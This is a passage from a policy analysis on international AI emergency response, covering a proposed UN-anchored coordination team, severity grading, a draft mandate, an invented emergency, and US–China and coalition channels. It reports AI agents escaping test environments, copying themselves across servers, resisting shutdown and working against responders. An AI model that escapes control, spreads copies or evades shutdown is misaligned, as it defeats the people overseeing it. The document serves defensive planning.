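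The United States and China are both UN members, but the membership of 191 other states gives a UN team no hold over a developer in either country. Wide membership is more useful for spreading a warning than for stopping its cause. The argument from membership would be much stronger if there were reason to think that Washington and Beijing would tell a UN team things they wouldn't tell each other, but none of the supporters gives one. The forum post concedes that the UN's legitimacy may be fading and would accept a new multilateral institution in its place.

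Only the last premise requires permanent staff. The Future Society's report notes that aviation and nuclear operators must hold regular emergency exercises, while people who work with AI may have had no training, or had it too long ago to remember. According to the report, practised skills and strong working relationships take years to develop. A standing team could also notice patterns across incidents. Gomez and colleagues include a test that treats small incidents with the same root cause as one larger incident, much as EU rules already require banks to do. The activity on the UN's statistics site, the Medicare intrusion and the first escapes from OpenAI's test environment all took place between April and June 2026. A team that knew of all three by the end of June might have raised the alarm before agents reached Hugging Face in July.

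Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have connected them at the time, and a team that receives no reports has little to learn from. The Future Society's report also warns that response procedures can become obsolete as AI advances. A team might therefore spend years practising procedures that don't suit the emergency it eventually faces.

### How big a team

Truby and the forum post both propose contact points, common ways of reporting incidents, regular exercises and some connection to the UN, and neither calls for an agency to police AI companies. The Future Society's report also supports exercises and secure channels between countries. Its participants disagreed about how far countries with different politics and tolerance for risk could follow common practices, but most favoured trying.

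Supporters differ more on what should exist between emergencies. The smallest version is a coordinator with a few staff who keep the list of contacts, organise exercises and call the right people together. This is closest to what Truby proposes, arguing that the world doesn't need "new, complicated institutions" and should connect what it already has. It would be cheap and could probably fit inside an existing UN office. But Truby also wants essential information to move in minutes, which would require someone to be on duty at all hours.

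A full duty centre would have people awake at all hours to receive alerts, and enough technical staff to check them. This model is consistent with the interim report's shared emergency response capacity and with the forum post's complaint that no one has technical teams in place to diagnose and contain harm from AI. Staffing a single desk day and night takes about five full-time employees, not counting specialists, and the centre might go months without a serious call.

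The third version is a roster of specialists managed by a small office. It suits AI emergencies in one respect, because nobody can predict whether the next one will need an expert in power grids, biology or language models. But someone must recognise an emergency before calling anyone, so the roster would need at least a modest duty desk. None of the main supporters has worked out this version in detail.

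### Why "standing", and why "anchored"

The alternative to a standing team is an ad hoc group that governments assemble once an emergency has begun. Such a group costs nothing in quiet years, and its organisers can choose members to suit the event. But they must also agree during the emergency on who leads it, which countries take part and who may see a company's secrets. Even OpenAI and Hugging Face, which had no evident reason to distrust each other, took four days to connect their investigations, and rival governments would probably take longer.

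Governments could settle many of these questions in advance without employing anyone. Chatham House (2026) has proposed ready-made agreements for this, along with crisis mandates for national AI institutes. Standing arrangements are therefore easier to justify than a standing team. Permanent staff are worth paying for if alerts need expert judgement within hours, or if the necessary skills fade without practice.

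Supporters also tend to speak of a team "anchored" in the UN, which is a looser arrangement than one run by it. If the UN ran the team, its members would be UN employees under a UN manager, and the Assembly would control their budget. The advisory body proposed an AI office of this kind. An anchored team would take its mandate from the UN and serve all member states, but national AI institutes, universities or another organisation could supply the staff and premises. This might make it easier to recruit specialists quickly and to reassure companies that their secrets would not circulate among 193 governments. It would also make responsibility harder to assign. If an anchored team raised a false alarm and a country shut down its power grid software as a result, the UN, the host organisation and the expert's usual employer could each blame the others.

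## What the team would do, from first alert to final review

No matter who employed its staff, a coordination team would need a written procedure that a duty officer could follow in the middle of the night. No published proposal appears to contain a complete one, but several supply parts. Truby lists the main components. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out escalation criteria in enough detail to apply. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers what responders must do before they can safely stand down.

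The team also has a working model in the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) emergency centre for nuclear and radiation accidents. The centre is on call around the clock and moves into full operation when a report meets set criteria, according to the IAEA's *From Preparedness to Resilience*.

The table turns these parts into eleven steps. The target times are all illustrative, and they are far shorter than most legal deadlines. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*.

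| Step | What comes in | Decision, and who takes it | Target time | Likely failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine watch | News, incident databases, messages from contact points | Does anything need a closer look? Duty officer | Continuous | Quiet weeks dull attention | IAEA practice |
| Receipt | A call or message | Open a case? Duty officer | 15 minutes | The caller is an impostor | Truby (contact points) |
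| Verification | The open case | Is it real, and is AI plausibly involved? Duty officer and an analyst | First answer in 2 hours | The company with the records doesn't reply | Gomez and colleagues (levels of confidence) |
| Severity grading | The evidence so far | Which level? Two analysts, working separately | 30 minutes | Worst-case guesses push every case to the top | Illustration, adapted from Gomez and colleagues |
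| Notification | The grade and the evidence for it | Who needs to know, and what can they do? Duty officer | 1 hour | The warning leaks, or is too vague to use | Gomez and colleagues |
| Activation | A top grade, or a government's request | Start emergency work? Coordinator | 1 hour | The coordinator waits for certainty | IAEA practice; Truby |
| Shared picture | Reports from everyone involved | What is confirmed, disputed or unknown? Lead analyst | 2 hours, then every 4 | People act on an old version | Illustration |
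| Matching | Requests for help and offers of it | Whose help to accept? The country that asked | First match in 12 hours | Helpers have interests of their own | Illustration |
| Public communication | Confirmed facts, forged messages | What to say in the team's name? Coordinator | 2 hours from activation | Forgeries fill the silence | Truby (trusted senders) |
| Stand-down | Signs that the activity has stopped | Return to routine watch? Coordinator, after consulting affected countries | First considered at 72 hours | Copies of the system lie dormant | Gruetzemacher |
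| Review | Logs, timelines, interviews | What should change? Reviewers from outside the team | Timeline in 30 days, report in 90 | Companies withhold records | Gomez and colleagues (no-blame reviews) |

### Checking an alert

On routine watch, duty officers would mostly read. Public databases are too slow to serve as an alarm. The OECD's incident monitor, the most automated of them, takes one to four days to process an event from news reports and does not check their accuracy. But duty officers could use the databases to look for incidents with a common cause. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing incidents over about 30 days if they may share a model or other infrastructure, 60 days if they involve similar uses or groups of people, and 90 days if different models misbehave in the same way. They think a single developer could reliably make only the first kind of match. The team would have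 to count from the date of each event, not the date of the report, since Australia heard about its Medicare breach 84 days late.

When an alert arrives, the duty officer would write down who is calling, what they saw and what they have already changed, then ring back on a number from the contact list. Callers who aren't on the list should get a case number too, since an independent researcher did much of the work on the UNCTAD case. Companies may hesitate to call. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, has suggested that incident reporting could grow into an international response centre that handles alerts without exposing companies to penalties for reporting in good faith (transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026). A coordination team couldn't promise that protection itself, because national laws set the penalties.

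The team would first verify whether the event happened, whether it is still going on and whether AI is plausibly involved. Gomez and colleagues propose dropping a case only if investigators are fairly confident that AI played no part. If the link is unclear, the case would stay open while investigators look for more evidence. The team could leave motive for later. The IAEA handles nuclear emergencies under the same arrangements whether they arise from accident, negligence or a deliberate act, so its staff don't need to determine the cause before they respond.

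The team would have no right to inspect anyone's servers, so it would have to ask the victim for logs, ask the likely developer to search its records and ask a national AI institute for a second opinion. An article in Just Security proposes a standing rapid response network among those institutes, which would make a second opinion easier to get. Some cases would still go unsolved, because more than a third of recent incidents have no known developer, according to Gomez and colleagues.

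Gruetzemacher leaves verification out of the framework but thinks a response should work even when verification goes badly. A coordination team therefore has reason to begin with steps it can easily reverse. A mistaken public statement is much harder to undo than a mistaken warning, which the team can correct with a second message.

### A severity scale

Gomez and colleagues use a five-level scale for harm and escalate at the top two levels. They treat reversibility separately, in four layers: whether anyone can halt the process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state (a model's weights, for example), and repair the wider damage to society. In each layer, *D* is the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. For example, if responders completely halt an AI system's harmful activity but its developer has permanently lost control of it, *D* is close to 0 in the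 first layer and 1 in the second. *D* is then also 1 in the last two layers, because nobody can restore a system they can't direct.

Responders can usually judge the first layer within hours, but the fourth may take years. Gomez and colleagues therefore base the initial decision on a ceiling, the worst value of *D* that the first reports support. They borrow the reasoning from environmental economics that if damage may be permanent and the facts are uncertain, it is worth giving something up to keep options open. But first reports are often so vague that they support almost any worst case. A provisional grade should probably expire after, say, six hours unless someone finds evidence for it.

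This is too much for a duty officer to work through at night. The simpler, illustrative scale below scores each of four questions from 0 to 3, counting both harm that has happened and harm that specific evidence suggests will happen soon.

| Score | Spread | Harm | Reversibility | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One organisation | None, or trivial | Days to undo | A known operator has shown it can stop the system |
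| 1 | Several organisations, or one that many others rely on | Limited and repairable | Weeks to undo, at some cost | A known operator says it can stop the system |
| 2 | Two or more countries | People hurt, or an essential service disrupted | Partly permanent | Nobody has found an operator who can stop it |
| 3 | Many countries, and still spreading | More than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or essential services down across a country | Mostly permanent | Attempts to stop it have failed |

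An event is at Level 1 (watch) if no score is above 1. It is at Level 3 (emergency) if spread scores at least 2 and either another question scores 3 or two others score 2. All other events are at Level 2 (alert). The figure of 50 people comes from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which also covers property damage of more than $1 billion.

The table grades the Hugging Face breach on two dates and the imagined blackout on a shared electricity grid, here affecting three countries.

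| Case | Spread | Harm | Reversibility | Control | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hugging Face, 21 July 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blackout in three countries | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

On 16 July nobody knew who owned the agents or whether they were still running. By 21 July OpenAI had identified them and stopped the tests, so the case drops a level, although the damage is the same. The blackout is an emergency because some patients who lost power at home may have died, even though the grid's operators disconnected the AI system within minutes.

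Gomez and colleagues would probably have graded the Hugging Face incident higher. They would escalate immediately, without waiting for harm, in three cases: the developer has no confirmed ability to intervene or shut the system down, a dangerous model's weights are stolen, or a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Read literally, the first rule would have called for an international response on 16 July. That might have been right, given what the agents went on to do inside OpenAI, but the same rule would also apply to many minor intrusions whose source is unknown.

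Gruetzemacher defines three classes of severity. The lowest covers loss of control that would be extremely costly to reverse, and the highest covers cases in which responders shut down power supplies to prevent something worse. These classes suit national emergency planners better than a duty desk, because none of the known 2026 breaches seems serious enough for even the lowest class.

Different people will grade the same event differently, so two analysts should grade each event separately. When MIT researchers compared severity ratings by language models with ratings by humans, the two differed in 20% of cases. If the analysts disagree, the team could use the higher grade until the provisional period ends.

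### From warning to review

A Level 2 grade leads to a warning, and a Level 3 grade leads to both a warning and activation. This roughly follows the distinction Gomez and colleagues draw between an alert, which offers information or help, and an escalation, which mobilises other governments. They would escalate if harm has occurred in several countries, if containment requires action abroad, or if permanent damage in one country affects others. They would consider an alert enough if a country lacks the expertise to respond, or if other developers may have the same weakness.

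A useful warning would contain technical signs that the recipient can search for, a note on how sure the team is, and one thing to do now. It could usually leave out the victim's name. The Future Society recommends intermediaries that share incident information in anonymous form, as similar centres already do in cybersecurity. However, a recipient who doesn't know where a warning came from may not take it seriously.

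In practice, one named coordinator or deputy should decide whether to activate the team, though who could lawfully do so is a separate matter. A Level 3 grade or a request from an affected government would normally trigger activation, and a coordinator who declined would have to record why.

Once active, the team would keep a single page listing what is confirmed, disputed and unknown. It would keep conflicting reports side by side, with their sources, until evidence resolves the conflict. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control from cases where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. In the second kind of case, the team should assume that the system can read anything posted online, and should keep the page off ordinary networks.

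The team would match requests for help with offers, some of which may come from parties with conflicts of interest. A developer's own engineers might know the most about a failing model but also have the most to hide, and a neighbouring government might want to look inside a rival's network. The team could list each helper's interests and let the country that asked for help choose whose help to accept.

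In public, the team would speak about its own work and repeat what governments had confirmed. It would mainly correct forgeries and tell people where to find genuine instructions.

When an emergency subsides, the team should drop to Level 2 before it returns to routine watch. An AI system may have left dormant copies on ordinary devices, so a day without activity is weak evidence that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher argues that responders must eliminate the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise they restore the conditions that allowed it to spread.

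Aviation offers a model for the review. Gomez and colleagues point out that international rules for air accidents separate the search for lessons from questions of blame and liability. The Future Society wants reviews to examine a company's operations as well as its model's behaviour. OpenAI's handling of its early warnings would belong in such a review.

### A draft mandate

No published proposal appears to include a mandate for such a team, so these clauses are an illustration.

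On its own initiative, the team may:

1. keep watch at all hours and receive reports from anyone
2. put questions to any contact point and ask for a reply by a set time
3. check reports against public information and whatever others choose to share
4. grade an event and send the grade, with its evidence and doubts, to the contact points concerned
5. tell the public that it is working on an event, and disown forgeries of its own messages

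With the consent of the state concerned, the team may:

6. send experts to a country or let them work on its networks from abroad
7. pass on confidential information from that state beyond the recipients it named
8. identify the state in public as affected

The team may never:

9. order anyone to shut down a system, or shut one down itself
10. hold passwords or off-switches for other people's systems
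11. collect intelligence, whether by entering networks, paying informants or gathering data unrelated to the event
12. assign blame while the event continues

Chatham House suggests that the UN's digital office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, and that organisations can use them without waiting for states to agree. The first five clauses seem modest enough to be adopted this way. Clause 7 would need a matching clause for companies, which will want the same protection for their secrets. If a company refused consent, the team could still share the technical signs of an attack without naming the source.

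The ban on assigning blame would be hard to keep, because responders often have to find out whose system is causing the trouble before anyone can stop it. The team could ask who can switch the system off and share the answer with the few people who need to contact the company that runs it. If the team published the company's name, most people would take that as blame, however careful the wording.

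The ban on intelligence work also has a weak point, because a team that gathers logs from many victims soon holds material that spy agencies would want. The team should therefore return or delete the logs after the review, even if this makes later patterns harder to find.

### The first 72 hours of an invented emergency

Suppose AI agents are running on rented servers in three countries, A, B and C. A and B have national AI institutes. C has a telecoms regulator with a small cybersecurity unit, but nobody who has worked on advanced AI.

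At hour 0, Country A's contact point calls the team. A hosting company there has noticed that stolen customer accounts are renting servers faster than any person could, and it suspects a criminal gang. The duty officer calls back to verify the caller's identity, opens a case and calls the contact points in the other two countries where the accounts have rented servers. Country B answers in ten minutes. Country C's listed official left the job in the spring, and the duty officer needs 90 minutes to find a replacement through the country's diplomats in New York.

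By hour 2 the reports conflict. A still blames a gang. B's institute has read files on one server and found agents planning their own next steps, with no sign of a person giving instructions. C has noticed only that its network is slow. A and B could both be right, since a gang might have launched the agents and then left them to run on their own. The files suggest that the agents use a model from a company in A, but when the team calls the company's emergency number, it gets a recorded message. Two analysts score spread and control at 2 and the other questions at 1, which makes the case Level 2. The team sends all three countries a list of the stolen accounts and tells them the origin is in dispute.

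By hour 6 the hosting company in A has closed the accounts, and the agents have reappeared on new servers in C, paid for with stolen cards. An attempt to stop them has failed, so control scores 3. The agents have also entered the booking system of C's largest hospital, which raises harm to 2. The case is at Level 3, and the coordinator activates the team.

Around the same time, hospitals in C receive a forged message in the team's name telling them to disconnect from the internet, and a cloned voice of C's health minister repeats the instruction on social media. Two hospitals comply and lose access to patient records. The team disowns the message within minutes. Only C's government can disown the cloned voice, and that takes three hours because officials have no agreed way to show that a denial is genuine. Nobody knows whether the agents or an opportunist made the forgeries, and the team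 doesn't speculate.

The company, whose lawyers had advised it to wait, replies at hour 19 after A's government rings the chief executive at home. It says it can't switch the agents off because they use a copy of a model that anyone can download, but its engineers explain how to recognise the model's traffic. By hour 24, C has asked for someone who can read the agents' files and tell its hosting companies which machines to disconnect. B's institute offers two analysts and one of the company's competitors offers ten. C accepts the two from B, who start work remotely.

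By hour 72, hosting companies in C have followed their own government's orders and disconnected every server the analysts identified. Nobody has seen new activity for 30 hours, but the files suggest the agents tried to copy themselves to office computers. The coordinator lowers the case to Level 2, releases the outside experts and sets a 30-day watch. Nobody yet knows who launched the agents, and the reviewers begin with a timeline.

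A and B could have done most of this by calling each other, perhaps more quickly. C gained the most because it received a warning it could use and help it could trust. The team could not make the silent company cooperate; only the company's own government could. The agents also spread slowly enough for people to coordinate by phone. If they had spread in minutes, only automatic safeguards would have been fast enough.

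### Work between emergencies

Several of the delays in the example would be easy to prevent. Governments and international organisations officially designate trained staff as contact points for the IAEA, which keeps the list private so that the lines stay free for emergencies. Another IAEA document describes the agency's secure system, which contact points can use at any hour to exchange urgent notices and follow-up information. A coordination team would need a similar system and a private contact list that includes companies as well as governments.

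Contact lists go out of date quickly, so the team could ring every contact point without warning a few times a year, sometimes at night, and ask for a decision on a made-up problem. How long the decision takes matters more than how quickly someone answers. For companies, the test might be whether the person who answers can order a search of the records without waiting for legal advice.

Exercises should be larger and less frequent. Truby wants joint exercises covering waves of disinformation, model failures and outages across several sectors. The Hugging Face timeline would also make a good script, with the dates hidden so that players must act on the evidence available at each point. Some exercises should include a company that never answers, and at least one should turn out to be a false alarm, since a team that only practises real emergencies may become too quick to declare one.

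The checklist in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* includes whether a country has held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024 and whether it has published reviews or improvements after incidents. The team could use the checklist to decide which countries to help first. But a country can meet both criteria and still be badly prepared, so the timed calls would be a useful check.

Backup communications have to work when the internet is down or when people don't trust what arrives through it. Besides radio, Truby points to emergency satellite equipment, for which existing telecommunications agreements already remove legal barriers. Authentication is probably harder, because a familiar voice no longer proves who is speaking. Contact points could keep printed code words in a safe and change them after each use. For messages to the public, Truby proposes that governments register trusted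 senders and alert templates in advance, which would have helped C's health ministry. Truby also wants governments to move early to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attack by quantum computers. Until they do, digital signatures may be less reliable than they appear.

The team should send a routine message over the backup radio every week, because people forget how to use equipment they only take out in a crisis. Radio can't carry much data, so each message would contain only a case number, a severity level and a request to call back.

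## The case for national response and direct channels between governments

In the invented emergency, hosting companies disconnected the servers because C's government ordered them to, and the company that had been silent answered because A's government phoned its chief executive. The coordination team mostly passed messages. Some governments conclude from cases like this that they should handle AI emergencies themselves and speak directly to the few other governments that matter. The United States holds a similar view, and Russia shares part of it. Both explained their positions at a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026.

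### The Security Council meeting

France convened the meeting as that month's president of the UN Security Council. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio spoke first, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also briefed the members.

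According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), all four wanted better incident reporting but proposed different measures. Bengio called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, accurate incident reporting and classification, plus secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security and common standards for testing models. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

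By Xinhua's account, none of them asked for a UN team to receive these reports or act on them. Amodei's notification system could be a phone line between a dozen governments. According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Altman told the Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people should help shape them. National response would meet that request about as well as a UN team would. Bengio's requests are harder to meet with a few phone lines, because a common definition needs many countries to adopt it.

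Speaking for the United States, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Kratsios had already told the Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an admiring account.

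Kratsios also wrote that the United States is committed to "diplomacy and dialogue" on the subject, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). So the American objection is to bodies that might direct American policy or companies, and a team that could never order a shutdown is not obviously one of them. Washington might still oppose the team, because the word "drift" suggests a worry about what a modest body could later become.

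Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that states decide at the national level how people keep control of AI systems, for instance by limiting where and how long a system operates or by switching it off in time. *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, gives the fullest account of the speech. Repkin also objected to the Council as a venue, arguing that Western states dominate it and could impose a self-serving approach on everyone else, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to be heard. He wanted cyberattacks that use AI to go to the Global Mechanism, a newer UN forum on information security. He wanted military AI to go to the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which had agreed a report by consensus earlier that month.

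Russia's position therefore allows for UN involvement, but Russia wants talks to be strictly between governments and to proceed by consensus. Each condition would be awkward for a coordination team. Consensus would let any one state block a decision, and limiting talks to governments would exclude the companies whose engineers have to stop the system.

Other countries wanted more from the UN. The French foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN framework (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026), and China called for shared global governance. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued that the Council could not wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026).

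### Why governments might prefer to act alone

Kratsios and Repkin talked more about sovereignty than about emergency response. The practical case for their view starts with legal power. A government can order a company to hand over records, halt a training run or cut off a customer, and it can prosecute people who refuse. It can also tell a grid operator to switch to manual control. A UN team can only request these steps, and since a government has to act in the end, involving the team means making an extra call.

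That is right about who must act, but a government can't use its legal power to respond to an incident it doesn't know about. Australia had full authority over its own Medicare portal and still learned of the intrusion 84 days late. Governments also have less legal power outside their borders. Australia can consider criminal charges after the event, but it could hardly have ordered a laboratory in California to stop a test that afternoon.

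The need for secrecy is a better argument for direct channels. A report of a serious incident may contain a working attack method and information a company would never show its competitors. Suppose, for illustration, that each government independently has a 1% chance of leaking a warning it receives. The chance of at least one leak is about 2% if two governments receive the warning and about 86% if all 193 member states do. Some of those governments also run hacking operations and could use the attack method themselves.

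A coordination team could reduce this risk by keeping the details to itself and sharing only the technical signs to search for. But its staff would come from many countries and its files would attract spies, so the supporters of direct channels are probably right about secrecy.

Supporters of national response can also point out that in most emergencies that start with a leading model, either the US or Chinese government can reach the developer. A call between the two governments could also prevent the most dangerous mistake, in which one side takes the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. The argument is weaker once anyone can download the model, because then neither government can recall it. It also doesn't address how to help victims, who may be in any country.

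The remaining worry is that a UN layer would be slow, or that states would use it against one another. Its speed depends on its design, and passing on a warning doesn't require a vote. In the invented emergency, the team reached all three governments within about two hours, and it spent most of that time looking for one official's replacement.

Politics would be harder to keep out. A government could press the team to name a rival's company, or to grade an ally's incident as minor. The country concerned would see even an honest grade as a judgement on it. Trump fears globalists at the UN and Repkin fears the West, so both their governments already expect others to use the organisation for their own ends.

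### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The best evidence that direct channels are politically possible is the channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that AI came up at trade talks in New York on 20 September between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. In talks before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan. The White House announced a channel on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day.

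Both texts are very short. The table compares them as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
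| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| What triggers an alert | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who operates the channel | Not stated | Not stated |
| How soon the other side must respond | Not stated | Not stated |

According to the White House, the two governments had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be harmless, but it is a discouraging start for two governments that will one day have to agree quickly on whether an event is an incident.

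In a November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, and said either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. That wording doesn't cover a case in which Chinese officials are the first to find American AI agents on Chinese servers, but the September texts are broad enough to include it.

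As of 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel, what was serious enough to report or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. At the September summit the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Officials might then struggle to decide which channel to use, since they may not know whether an unexplained cyberattack is a military matter.

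It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. US and Chinese officials were due to meet in Shenzhen to discuss communication protocols for AI incidents, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor progress on the channel. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

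The military agreement could help when someone misreads an alert, because a person would have to approve any major response, provided both armies keep to it. It won't make either side more willing to send alerts. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. The US Commerce Department had also tightened China's access to advanced chips that week. A Chinese official who reported a failure at a Chinese laboratory might reasonably expect Washington to cite it as a reason for more restrictions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. That may build some trust, but the most important alerts are likely to reveal a lot of sensitive information.

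Even so, two rivals that disagree about global governance went from trade talks to an agreement in principle within days, while the UN's advisory body spent nine months consulting on its emergency function and then mostly dropped it. Neither government has publicly shown the work needed to turn the two paragraphs about the channel into a working one.

### Secrets that suit a small circle

Some warnings suit direct channels better than others. A warning about a weakness in widely used encryption suits them well, because anyone who learned how to exploit the weakness could start doing so. If an AI model found such a weakness during testing, the weakness would be a hazard but not yet an AI incident, because nobody would have suffered harm or a breach.

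The developer could tell its own government, which could warn the operators of its most sensitive networks and ask one trusted ally to check the result. A UN team would struggle to involve more countries without revealing the secret.

Such a case would also be unusually easy to handle. The developer would have little reason to hide the finding, nobody would need to stop an AI system, and the main advice, to move to stronger encryption, would be safe to publish. None of this would be true of a runaway agent on rented servers in three countries.

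The first government to learn of an emergency would also choose which others to brief, and it would probably start with its closest intelligence partners. If the emergency involved a weakness in encryption, a government that knew early could protect its own messages and, for a while, perhaps read those of others. A country told last would have no good way to be sure that its messages had not been read.

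### Countries outside the channels

Interest in AI now extends beyond the countries that build it. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in September's General Assembly debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Most of those speakers represent governments with no special channel to Washington or Beijing.

The US–China channel would have done little for the known victims of 2026, since none of those named so far is Chinese. Even a close American ally can miss out, as Australia did over the Medicare intrusion. A poorer country may also need more than a warning, as Country C did, because it had nobody who could read the agents' files.

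Supporters of direct channels could reply that other countries should set up their own. If each of the other 191 member states had one line to Washington and one to Beijing, there would be 382 lines, compared with 193 to a central team. Many could run through existing embassies or cybersecurity offices, so setting them up would take less work than the number suggests. The difficulty is getting someone in Washington to answer at night and treat the call as urgent when a small country has little to offer in return.

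Another reply is that the big powers have selfish reasons to warn others. Agents that spread through servers in Country C may well come back to servers in California, and an infected hospital network can endanger its neighbours. This is plausible for anything that spreads, but Washington has much less reason to hurry over an incident like the Medicare intrusion, where the damage stays in one country.

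Countries could also become less dependent on warnings by building their own expertise. President Macron told the General Assembly that countries must build the capacity to audit AI models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", although he also wants closer international cooperation in sensitive areas. National expertise would be valuable under any arrangement, but experts are scarce even in rich countries, and a health ministry that starts training people now will still be vulnerable for years. Repkin proposes discussing AI cyberattacks in a specialised UN forum, which would let such a ministry join the discussion but would not give it anyone to call during an attack.

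A stronger reply is that some countries will inevitably hear late, and that an open system would be worse for everyone. If the US and China expected their secrets to reach 193 governments, they might stop sharing them with anyone. This is a good reason not to route every alert through the UN, but a weaker reason not to have a coordination team, because a team with no right to demand information cannot stop two governments from calling each other first. The team would depend on one of them choosing to pass information on, which neither appears to have promised to do.

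## The case for a coalition, a framework or an agency first

Many people who want international action on AI would start with a coalition of willing states, common rules or a full international agency rather than a UN emergency team. In September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation saw coalitions, the US–China channel and the UN's own processes advancing in parallel, and thought they might eventually come together at the UN. If they do, much of this disagreement is about what to build first.

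### A coalition of willing states

On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a one-page statement on the most advanced AI models (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 original signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries, plus Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries and the Commission. By 2 November the number had reached about 30, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

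The early signatories included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China were not among them (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026), nor were Britain, France, Japan or India.

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

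That last phrase describes something different from an emergency team. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon, so states could meet before anything had gone wrong. But an emergency can come from a model that has crossed no threshold, like the grid software in the imagined blackout. And if agents are already spreading, waiting for ministers to meet would delay disconnecting the servers that run them.

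The argument for starting with a coalition is that trust and skill matter more than universal membership. In an emergency, a government is useful to the others if it can supply technical evidence, keep a secret or act against the AI system. One that can do none of these adds a possible leak and another party to consult. If each government again has a 1% chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 19% with 21 recipients and 86% with all 193 UN members. A small group can also practise together and correct its procedures quickly. The 24-hour network of police contacts for cybercrime started with the G8 countries in 1997 and later took in dozens of others.

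The Finnish–Norwegian group doesn't fit this argument very well. Its members agreed on a text, and nobody chose them for their discretion or technical ability. Estonia, for example, would hardly send the details of a working cyberattack to Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia. Few of the leading developers are in these countries. The group could still help with containment, because Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore host many data centres and could order the operators to cut off runaway agents.

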